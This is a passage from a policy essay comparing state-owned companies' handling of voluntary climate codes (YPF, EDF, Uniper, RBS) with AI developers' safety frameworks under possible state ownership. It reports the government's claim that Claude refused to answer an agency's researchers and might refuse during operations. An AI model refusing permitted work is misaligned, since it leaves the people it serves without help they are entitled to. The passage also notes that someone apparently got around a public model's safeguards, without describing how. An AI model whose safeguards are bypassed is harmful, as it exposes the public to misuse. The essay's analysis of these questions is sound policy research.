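A decade later, YPF was late again, filing its 2023 report on 28 March 2024, almost three months after the final deadline. It kept its membership, as Petrobras did in similar circumstances. The UN Global Compact still lists YPF as active, with its next report due in July 2027. Argentina has changed president three times since the expropriation. The latest president, Javier Milei, took office in December 2023 and is a fierce critic of the UN's development agenda.

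YPF probably stayed in the Compact because membership required little of it. YPF's *Sustainability report 2020* also served as that year's report to the Compact, and a company with shares traded in New York would probably publish something similar anyway. The Compact's ten principles do not limit oil production, so they did not conflict with the government's reason for seizing the company. YPF's long membership is therefore weak evidence of whether a state-owned company would keep a code that conflicted with its government's goals.

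YPF still lists the Compact among the global initiatives it belongs to. It may have stayed in without anyone deciding that it should, since its managers only had to continue a routine that had started under Repsol.

It also helped that YPF had joined in its own name. A parent company's membership covers its subsidiaries, so if only Repsol had signed, YPF would have lost its coverage when it left the group, without anyone deciding to withdraw.

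A code that a foreign parent writes for its whole group is even more vulnerable when a state seizes one of the group's companies. The local company might keep the code, but the parent could no longer enforce it. Its auditors would stop coming, and employees could no longer take complaints to headquarters. The new owner never agreed to the code, so it could stop working even if nobody repealed it.

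### EDF's targets before and after full state ownership

The French state already controlled EDF before it bought out the other shareholders in 2023, so the purchase is an example of a state-owned company losing its outside investors and stock exchange listing. In the earlier example of Norvik Power, a similar purchase put a climate target at risk because the ministry had never wanted one.

EDF tightened its emissions targets. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* gives the old targets, set in 2020. EDF (2023) announced new targets for its direct emissions in November 2023, a few months after the buyout, and EDF's *Climate Policy Engagement Review 2024* (2025) describes stricter targets for scope 3 emissions.

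| EDF's goal | For 2030, set in 2020 | For 2030, after the buyout | For 2035, after the buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions (million tonnes) | 25 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (grams) | 35 | 30 | 22 |
| Cut in scope 3 emissions from 2019 | 28% | 35% | 45% |

Full state ownership may not be why EDF strengthened its targets, despite the timing. EDF had already scheduled an update for 2023 and reported that its emissions were falling faster than the old targets required. Its direct emissions in 2022 were 24 million tonnes, already below its 2030 target of 25 million.

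The new targets for direct emissions are not very demanding either. EDF's *Net zero emissions by 2050* puts direct emissions in 2025 at 15 to 16 million tonnes, depending on the measure, which is about the level promised for 2030. EDF emitted 26.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, already below its 2030 goal. Its interim 2027 target is 18 million tonnes, so it could emit at least 2 million tonnes more than in 2025 and still meet it.

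Part of this progress came from nuclear power. Corrosion problems reduced the output of EDF's French reactors in 2021 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2025 the group's direct emissions fell by 7.3 million tonnes, and about half of that fall was in mainland France, where nuclear output could recover from its low level. EDF would have wanted to repair its reactors even without a climate target.

The loss of outside shareholders probably mattered little because they had not been pushing EDF in a different direction from the state. At the 2022 annual meeting, 99.87 per cent of the votes supported EDF's climate transition plan. The state cast most of those votes, but hardly any other shareholders can have voted against the plan.

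EDF's targets also fit French policy. The national low-carbon strategy includes a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 and an expected 37 per cent fall in emissions from electricity production between 2015 and 2030. EDF projected a 45 per cent cut in its own direct emissions in France over that period. Under the theory, a state-owned company would be expected to keep a code that fits government policy. A harder test would come if a French government wanted EDF to build gas plants.

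It is unclear who decided on the stricter targets. EDF's board may have chosen them, or the government may have had a say. EDF describes its climate plan as supported "at the highest levels of governance" of the group. The targets that chief executive Luc Rémont announced in 2023 remained in place after the government replaced him in 2025.

Outside approval of EDF's targets has changed since the buyout. The Science Based Targets initiative judged EDF's 2020 pathway consistent with keeping global warming well below 2°C. In support of its newer targets, EDF cites assessments against a stricter 1.5°C limit by the rating agency Moody's and by TPI, which assesses companies' climate plans. EDF does not claim the initiative's approval for these newer targets.

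### Uniper's targets under German ownership

Uniper, a German gas and power company, depended heavily on Russian gas. When Gazprom cut its deliveries in 2022, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at far higher prices, and the German government rescued it.

Fortum had already set climate targets for the group that included Uniper. According to Energy Connects' *Fortum, Uniper to reduce Scope 3 emissions by 35%*, the group promised to at least halve emissions from its European power generation between 2019 and 2030 and to make that generation carbon neutral by 2035. It planned to be carbon neutral across all its activities by 2050.

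In August 2023, less than a year after the takeover, Uniper brought the 2050 date forward to 2040 and announced a large green investment programme. Energy Connects' *Uniper to Invest €8 Billion in Green Transformation This Decade* reports the plan, and Uniper's *Climate Transition Plan 2025* (2025) shows how the plan changed over the next two years.

| Uniper's goal | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End commercial coal power | By 2029 | By 2029 |
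| Carbon neutrality for own operations and purchased energy | 2035 | 2040 |
| Carbon neutrality for all emissions | 2040 | 2040 |
| Green share of generating capacity in 2030 | 80% | About 50% |
| Invest €8 billion in the transformation | By 2030 | By the early 2030s |

The German state does not deserve all the credit for the 2023 improvement. Uniper had recovered from the crisis faster than expected, which chief executive Michael Lewis said had given the company "latitude for new growth and corporate transformation". The state's rescue may have made the recovery possible, but once profits returned, Uniper might have announced a green plan under any owner.

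Uniper then weakened the plan while still under the same state owner. S&P Global reports that Uniper cut its planned investment up to 2030 by €3 billion because renewables and hydrogen were developing more slowly than expected. It also postponed its target for making its own operations carbon-neutral from 2035 to 2040. The 2035 target dated from Fortum's ownership, so it had initially survived the change of owner.

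Uniper still promises carbon neutrality, but with conditions. It will offset its remaining emissions only "to the extent economically viable", and its scope 3 emissions are to decline in line with the market, customers' behaviour and political targets. If customers keep buying natural gas, Uniper could miss its scope 3 goal and cite these conditions as the reason.

The goal for green capacity is harder to follow. Hydropower and nuclear power made up only about a quarter of Uniper's capacity in 2024, so the original goal of 80 per cent by 2030 would have required a very different mix of plants. The 2025 plan sets a target of about 50 per cent and mentions gas plants that could later reach net zero. *Climate protection*, a summary of Uniper's targets on its website, still showed about 80 per cent in mid-2026. The two figures may be based on different definitions of green capacity. If not, Uniper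 lowered the target in its plan but kept the old one on its website.

Spending is a better measure of conduct. Uniper would have needed to spend about €1 billion a year to invest €8 billion between 2023 and 2030. In 2024, it invested a little over €200 million in its main transformation projects. At that rate, investing €8 billion would take almost 40 years, though large projects often start slowly.

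As of July 2026, Uniper planned to invest about €5 billion by 2030, according to Reuters' *Uniper targets data centres in strategy shift, plans €5 billion in investment*. More than half would go to flexible power generation, which can increase output when wind and sunshine are scarce. That leaves less than €2.5 billion for everything else, including renewables.

Not every change since the takeover weakened Uniper's climate goals. Uniper now aims to cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by at least 55 per cent between 2019 and 2030, a slightly larger cut than Fortum's goal for European power generation. Uniper is also unusually frank about the target's limits, and does not claim that the target is sufficiently compatible with holding warming to 1.5°C.

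Uniper has also kept its 2029 date for ending commercial coal power. German law allows coal plants to run until 2038, so the commitment is voluntary, but it was probably becoming cheaper to keep. Uniper's direct emissions, excluding its former Russian business, fell by about 42 per cent between 2021 and 2024. The company attributes the decline since 2022 to poor market conditions for coal power and to plants that had closed or stopped selling electricity commercially.

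Uniper's managers made the announcement, but government policy influenced the changes. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany planned to support up to 20 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity by 2030 as a backup for wind and solar power. Referring to this energy policy, Lewis said Uniper would have more gas plants than it had expected "because the German government needs flexible capacity". Uniper planned to compete for the support in public auctions, and a privately owned Uniper would have had much the same incentive to build gas plants. As owner, the state could have objected to the weaker targets, but it had little reason to oppose a strategy that served its own policy.

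Some other European power companies strengthened their climate targets at about the time of Uniper's retreat. Statkraft, which the Norwegian state owns, brought its scope 3 net zero target forward by ten years, and Verbund, which the Austrian state controls, adopted its first net zero target. E.ON, a private German company, eased an interim target. These companies are too few to establish a pattern by ownership, especially as Statkraft and Verbund rely mainly on hydropower and have fewer emissions of their own to cut.

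Germany is preparing to sell Uniper. Possible buyers include the Czech energy group EPH and CPPIB, which invests Canadian public pension money. A sale would allow another comparison of pledges before and after a change of owner, this time without an emergency. Uniper's coal exit date would be especially useful to track, because it is soon enough for a researcher to check and a buyer might profit from running a plant for longer.

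### Royal Bank of Scotland and the limits of a court challenge

Nobody is known to have forced the new owners of YPF, EDF or Uniper to take a position on the companies' voluntary commitments. Campaigners tried to force the British government to do so after it rescued Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2008.

People & Planet, a student campaign group, argued that RBS financed more projects that harmed the climate or human rights than other banks did. The government disputed this. The group challenged the Treasury's policy of managing its RBS shares commercially, and wanted the government to use them to change the bank's lending. It did not ask a court to enforce a particular pledge by RBS.

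The High Court of Justice's judgment in *The Queen on the application of People and Planet v HM Treasury* (2009) describes that policy in detail. The Treasury held its shares through a company called UK Financial Investments (UKFI), which was to protect their value and prepare them for sale. UKFI would act like any other engaged shareholder and stay out of day-to-day decisions, and RBS's board would continue to set the bank's strategy.

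In July 2009 Treasury officials considered whether UKFI should ask the rescued banks to do more for the environment and human rights than was in their commercial interest. They accepted that this could make a limited contribution to the government's climate aims, but advised against it for several reasons:

- It could harm the banks' finances and discourage the investors who might later buy the shares.
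- It would affect only RBS and Lloyds, the other large bank in which the state had a major stake, and put them at a disadvantage against their competitors.
- It would cut across the directors' legal duty to manage each bank in the interests of all its shareholders.
- Regulation or incentives for the whole industry would work better.

Treasury officials expected UKFI to use its influence if RBS's environmental policies were worse than other banks' and this reduced the value of the shares. UKFI could press for policies "at least as advanced as those of other major banks". Private investors had given RBS an incentive to keep voluntary codes, and the Treasury meant to preserve it by having the state behave like an investor.

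But a standard based on other banks does not stop a bank from weakening its commitments if the whole industry does so. HSBC and UBS have since postponed climate targets. If RBS's owner had still applied the 2009 policy, RBS could have done the same without falling behind its competitors.

The government also made an exception to its arm's-length policy. It wanted the rescued banks to lend more to households and businesses to help the economy recover. It was willing to have aims for their lending when it considered a problem urgent enough, but it did not consider climate change that urgent.

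In October 2009, Mr Justice Sales refused permission for the case to proceed. The campaigners had argued that earlier government statements created a legal expectation of a greener policy, but he found those statements far too general. He also saw no breach of human rights law. The campaigners' best argument was that officials had not followed the Treasury's own guidance on assessing new policies, but Sales held that the guidance left the Treasury very wide discretion and that officials had taken the environment and human rights into account.

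The campaigners said they would appeal, according to Platform's *High Court decision* (2009). They also brought a second challenge over a further £25 billion of public money for RBS. They argued that the Treasury should have assessed the likely effects on human rights and the environment before committing the money, according to The Independent's *RBS bailout faces legal attack thanks to bank's lending record*.

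The 2009 ruling did not require the state to be a passive owner. Sales read the officials' point about directors' duties as a good reason against a more demanding policy, not as a legal bar. The court left the choice to the Treasury, which let RBS's board set lending policy. The government could have tried to impose stricter conditions, but private investors still held 30 per cent of RBS and might have sued if the conditions reduced the value of their shares. France no longer has to consider private shareholders at EDF.

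## How far the record applies to AI safety frameworks

The record of state-owned companies is mostly about ownership, so it applies much better to plans for the state to own AI developers than to plans for it to control them in other ways. State ownership and state pressure do not always go together. The British government chose not to press Royal Bank of Scotland on climate change, even though it owned most of the bank. In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to give up two limits on how its models may be used, without owning the company.

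### What developers promise

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A key part of these frameworks is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which the developer promises to take certain precautions if a model has a certain dangerous ability.

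A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the precautions. Amazon's framework, for example, has thresholds for the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Developers promise to test their models against such thresholds and to add safeguards when a model reaches one. Safeguards include security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model, and filters that block dangerous requests. Developers may also promise to publish what they find, and Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short.

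| Clause | Similar promise elsewhere | Who can check it | How soon a breach could do harm | What a government might gain from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Scope of a climate target | Anyone with both versions of the text | When a model passes the old threshold | Fewer limits on models it wants to use |
| Tests | Measuring emissions | The developer and any testers it admits | As soon as people use an untested model | Earlier access to new models |
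| Safeguards | Pollution controls at a power station | The developer, though outsiders can probe some of them | Within hours or days of a release or theft | Models that refuse fewer requests |
| Publication | Yearly report to the Global Compact | Anyone | Indirectly, if others miss a warning | Secrecy about what its models can do |
| Pause | Closing a coal plant early | Mostly insiders | When the next model is ready | A lead over rival countries |

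A climate target usually has a number and a date, whereas a capability threshold often depends on the developer's own judgement of how much a model would help an attacker. A developer can therefore break its promise without any figure showing it.

Harm can also come faster from an AI model than from a power plant. If the invented Norvik Power closes a plant a year late, it adds one year's emissions and can make up for them with deeper cuts later. A developer that releases a dangerous model a day too early may be unable to undo the damage, especially if someone has copied the weights. A yearly report like the one the Compact requires would come too late to prevent this.

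Governments don't gain from every breach of a safety framework. After reports that OpenAI's software agents had broken into federal websites, President Trump threatened to penalize AI companies if their agents did this. A government also has good reason to want a model's weights protected from foreign spies, whoever owns the developer.

### How private developers have treated their promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may only fall behind its competitors. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the new text, which makes a delay depend on Anthropic having a significant lead. The pledge could therefore count as weakened instead of dropped, but a company in a close race would never have to act on it.

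Anthropic made this change openly, publishing a marked-up copy that shows every alteration to the policy since version 2.2. Few of the companies that quietly moved their climate targets did the same. Anthropic's reason resembles those given by Equinor, Shell and Woodside, which all blamed conditions outside their control when they retreated from their targets.

Zhu looked for the same behaviour across the industry by comparing successive versions of the developers' frameworks. Zhu tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions to see whether each became stronger, became weaker or disappeared. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

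Private companies treat climate targets in much the same way, so this record is not unusually poor. In Harvard University's data on American companies, about 74 per cent of the revisions that changed a climate target's ambition lowered it. The two figures count different things, since one framework contains dozens of commitments, so the close match is partly luck.

Many changes to frameworks are also hard to notice. In 64 per cent of the changes that mattered, the developer's own account of the revision did not explain what had changed and in which direction. In 30 per cent, the account did not mention the type of commitment involved. Developers left 70 per cent of weakenings unexplained in this way, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict this difference.

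The coding should be read with some caution. A Claude model did the first round, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows one by one, but no second person coded them independently.

A weaker text also doesn't prove weaker conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a developer might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. This would be the opposite of decoupling, and a reader of the published text alone could easily mistake it for a retreat.

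In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI the highest at 83 per cent and Apple the lowest at 13 per cent.

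The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security may keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models.

The Biden White House obtained these promises but set up no way to monitor them. They formally outlasted the administration, but promises can easily do so when nobody checks compliance, as with Argentina's oil company YPF and the Global Compact.

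### The stakes under discussion

President Trump told TIME magazine in September 2026 that he would not nationalise the leading AI developers. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) reports the exchange in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* and adds that Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

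OpenAI has been more willing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. Altman later suggested that OpenAI contribute 5 per cent and other leading developers a similar share.

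Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. Axios' *Trump* (2026) describes his proposal as a one-time 50 per cent tax that the top AI companies would pay in stock.

None of these ideas appears to have become a deal by early December 2026. In November Trump also said he had considered a stake in the chip maker Nvidia, which has published its own AI risk framework. According to CBS News, the Democrats have since won control of Congress, and some want to investigate the stakes the government already holds.

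The proposals differ in how much say they would give the government, and so in which evidence from state-owned companies applies to them.

| Form of control | What the government could do to a safety framework | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and no board seat, as at Intel | Ask for changes and vote with others | Very little, since such a company is not an SOE |
| 5% held by a public fund | As above, if the fund votes its shares | Holdings of sovereign wealth funds |
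| Golden share, as at US Steel | Veto the decisions that the agreement lists | No statistics separate this form |
| 50% of the shares | Choose or block directors, if the shares carry votes | Equinor, YPF and Royal Bank of Scotland |
| Full ownership | Appoint the board and instruct it | EDF, Uniper and American public utilities |

The evidence gives little reason to expect a state stake of 5 or 10 per cent to change much in either direction. Hsu and colleagues found no environmental advantage where a sovereign wealth fund held the shares. A fund that exists to pay dividends has even less reason to care about a company's safety tests.

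A government with a stake in an AI company would have a reason to care about its share price. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and observes that the government would profit from helping the company grow. Private shareholders have the same incentive, but they don't write the rules. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that such stakes turn a neutral referee into someone with an interest in the teams. Konisky and Teodoro's research on public utilities suggests that regulators are more lenient with bodies their own government owns, though a 2 per cent stake is a much weaker tie than full ownership.

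A golden share can matter more than a larger ordinary holding. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the Trump administration used its special rights at US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar right at an AI developer could let a government block a delay to a new model, but it could also let the government block an unsafe release or a weaker safety framework. The effect would depend on which decisions the agreement covered and on who was president.

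Senator Sanders's plan is the closest match to the state-owned companies in the record. A holder of half the votes can usually decide the outcome of a vote when the other shareholders are scattered. But Norway held two-thirds of Equinor and voted for a weaker climate plan, so an owner with the power to protect a code may not use it.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

Until 2026 Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under contracts that ruled out two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These limits were terms of sale and not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company had likewise set them for itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court's opinion:

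- In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term.
- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

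The label also let the government bar its contractors from using Claude. Axios (2026) wrote that the United States was treating Anthropic in a way it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic went to court over the designations Hegseth had made under two different laws, and won one case and lost the other. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

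The Washington judges did not find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the law did not require a bad motive, and it was enough that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

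Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief, which MeriTalk summarises in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that companies can't keep promises about safety if any safeguard the department dislikes may bring a designation. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse the request.

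As a private company, Anthropic could hold out against the government because it had other customers and could sue. A government with a majority stake could have replaced the directors without needing a supply chain law, and a wholly state-owned Anthropic would hardly have sued its owner. An arm's-length owner might have left the contract terms to the board, as Singapore leaves Temasek's climate targets to Temasek, but a government that felt this strongly about military use would have been tempted to make an exception. Britain made one at Royal Bank of Scotland when it wanted more lending.

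However, private ownership did not protect all of Anthropic's commitments. In the same month that it refused Hegseth and kept the limits the government opposed, the company dropped its pledge to pause, citing competition with other developers.

The government sometimes wants stronger safeguards, too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a later dispute in which officials had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a model for the general public, because they believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Within a few months, the government had asked for fewer limits on its own use of the company's models and more limits on everyone else's. The model of owner alignment predicts this pattern, in which a state supports the parts of a code that suit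 it and resists the rest.

### Arguments over nationalisation

The Cairo Review essay describes both disputes as steps in "soft nationalization", in which a government gains more and more control over AI developers without buying them. It predicts that Washington will begin with reporting and testing, then require permission for some models, and then tie the developers closely to the military. The government would seize a company only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The essay argues that China has less need to seize its developers because it can already steer them through permits, computing power and partnerships with state-owned companies.

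If that forecast is right, a company's list of shareholders will not reliably show who controls its safety framework. A statistical study would classify Anthropic as private even if government officials approved every release. Some of the SOE research still helps, because Cuervo-Cazurra and colleagues describe governments that steer companies through loans, permits and informal pressure. But most of the studies measure the state's influence by its shares.

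R Street uses "soft" nationalisation differently, to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, and rejects it along with full state ownership. It argues that officials would start to pick winners, companies would compete for political favour, and governments would interfere with what AI models are allowed to output. It cites the OECD's finding that politically motivated owners often meddle in state-owned companies.

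The OECD's finding is sound, but it supports only part of the argument. The effect of meddling on a safety framework depends on what the meddler wants, and state-owned companies' environmental ratings are on average no worse than those of similar private ones. R Street is mainly concerned with innovation and free speech, and it does not claim that private developers keep their safety promises. It prefers rules and taxes that apply to every company, much as the British Treasury preferred in 2009 to regulate all banks.

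Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue the opposite in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They point out that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI more safely than large corporations would, and believe the need to please investors has since changed them. If the companies fail financially, they want the government to turn the companies' research into something like the national laboratories and run their computing like a public water or electricity utility. Congress would oversee the research, and the amount of training would depend on the public benefit.

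Zhu's findings give some support to their complaint about private ownership. Their remedy assumes that the public owner would want more restraint than investors do, and the present US government has said otherwise. CoinGape reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected proposals to slow development, even though the heads of both companies had backed them. A state-owned OpenAI would probably have found it harder to pause that month than a private one.

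The comparison with utilities also offers limited reassurance, because Konisky and Teodoro found that American public utilities broke environmental law more often than private ones. EDF's climate targets became stricter under full state ownership, but they suited French policy. A nationalised AI developer's safety framework would similarly need the support of the current government and of those elected after it.

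The proposal has one advantage over an emergency rescue like Uniper's. A government that planned a takeover in advance could write the safety framework into the law creating the new agency. Later governments could change the law, but only in public.

### Where the comparison holds

AI developers resemble companies with climate targets in the ways that matter most to the theory. They make promises that are expensive to keep and that outsiders value but can't easily check, and their competitors may not have made the same promises. When the promises become more expensive to keep, developers change the wording, regardless of who owns the company.

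The evidence on takeovers also applies fairly well to the first year or two after a government buys a stake in an AI developer. The government would inherit a published framework, a safety team and testing routines, much as the new owners of YPF and Uniper inherited earlier promises. An unchanged framework soon after the purchase would therefore be weak evidence about the new owner.

The prediction about elections should also apply to AI safety frameworks. It matters more for AI than for power stations, because a developer that softens one sentence in its framework can release a finished model the same week.

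### Where it breaks down

Governments own power companies to get electricity, and carbon dioxide is a by-product. A cheap way to make electricity without emissions would therefore remove the conflict between the code and the owner's aims. With AI, a government may want the dangerous ability itself. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Cyber thresholds are meant to catch models that can find such weaknesses, so better technology makes the conflict worse. The nearest parallel among the climate cases is Saudi Arabia's interest in selling oil, to which Aramco responded by setting a target so weak that the company had little need to break it.

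Arms makers and nuclear weapons laboratories would be a closer match than oil companies, but research on voluntary codes barely covers them, and the Global Compact excludes some of them.

Secrecy makes the difference larger. Outsiders can measure a state oil company's gas flares by satellite without its help, but they can't observe from a distance whether a developer ran the tests it promised. AI safety frameworks also have no public register like the Compact's, so Zhu assembled one from company websites and the Internet Archive, and found nine cases in which a developer had changed a document's text but kept the same address or version label. A developer under military control could also classify its test results. It might then protect its weights better than any private company does and still score zero on a test like Wang and colleagues', which counts only public evidence.

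A voluntary accord on AI safety that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed with the Trump administration could partly fill this gap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee on compliance to meet by the end of January 2027. But if the government owned shares in the companies, it would be supervising an accord from which it also stood to profit. Outsiders would also learn little unless the auditors published their findings.

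Frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any material change within 30 days, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office. These rules would make it harder for a new owner to withdraw a framework unnoticed. But they don't require developers to list every change, so an owner could still weaken individual commitments and explain the revision in general terms.

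The AI record is short, too. Equinor has reported to the Compact for more than two decades, whereas the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023. Anthropic has already published nine versions of its policy. Researchers have years to compare an oil company's 2030 target with its emissions, but an AI developer may replace a commitment before anyone can test it.
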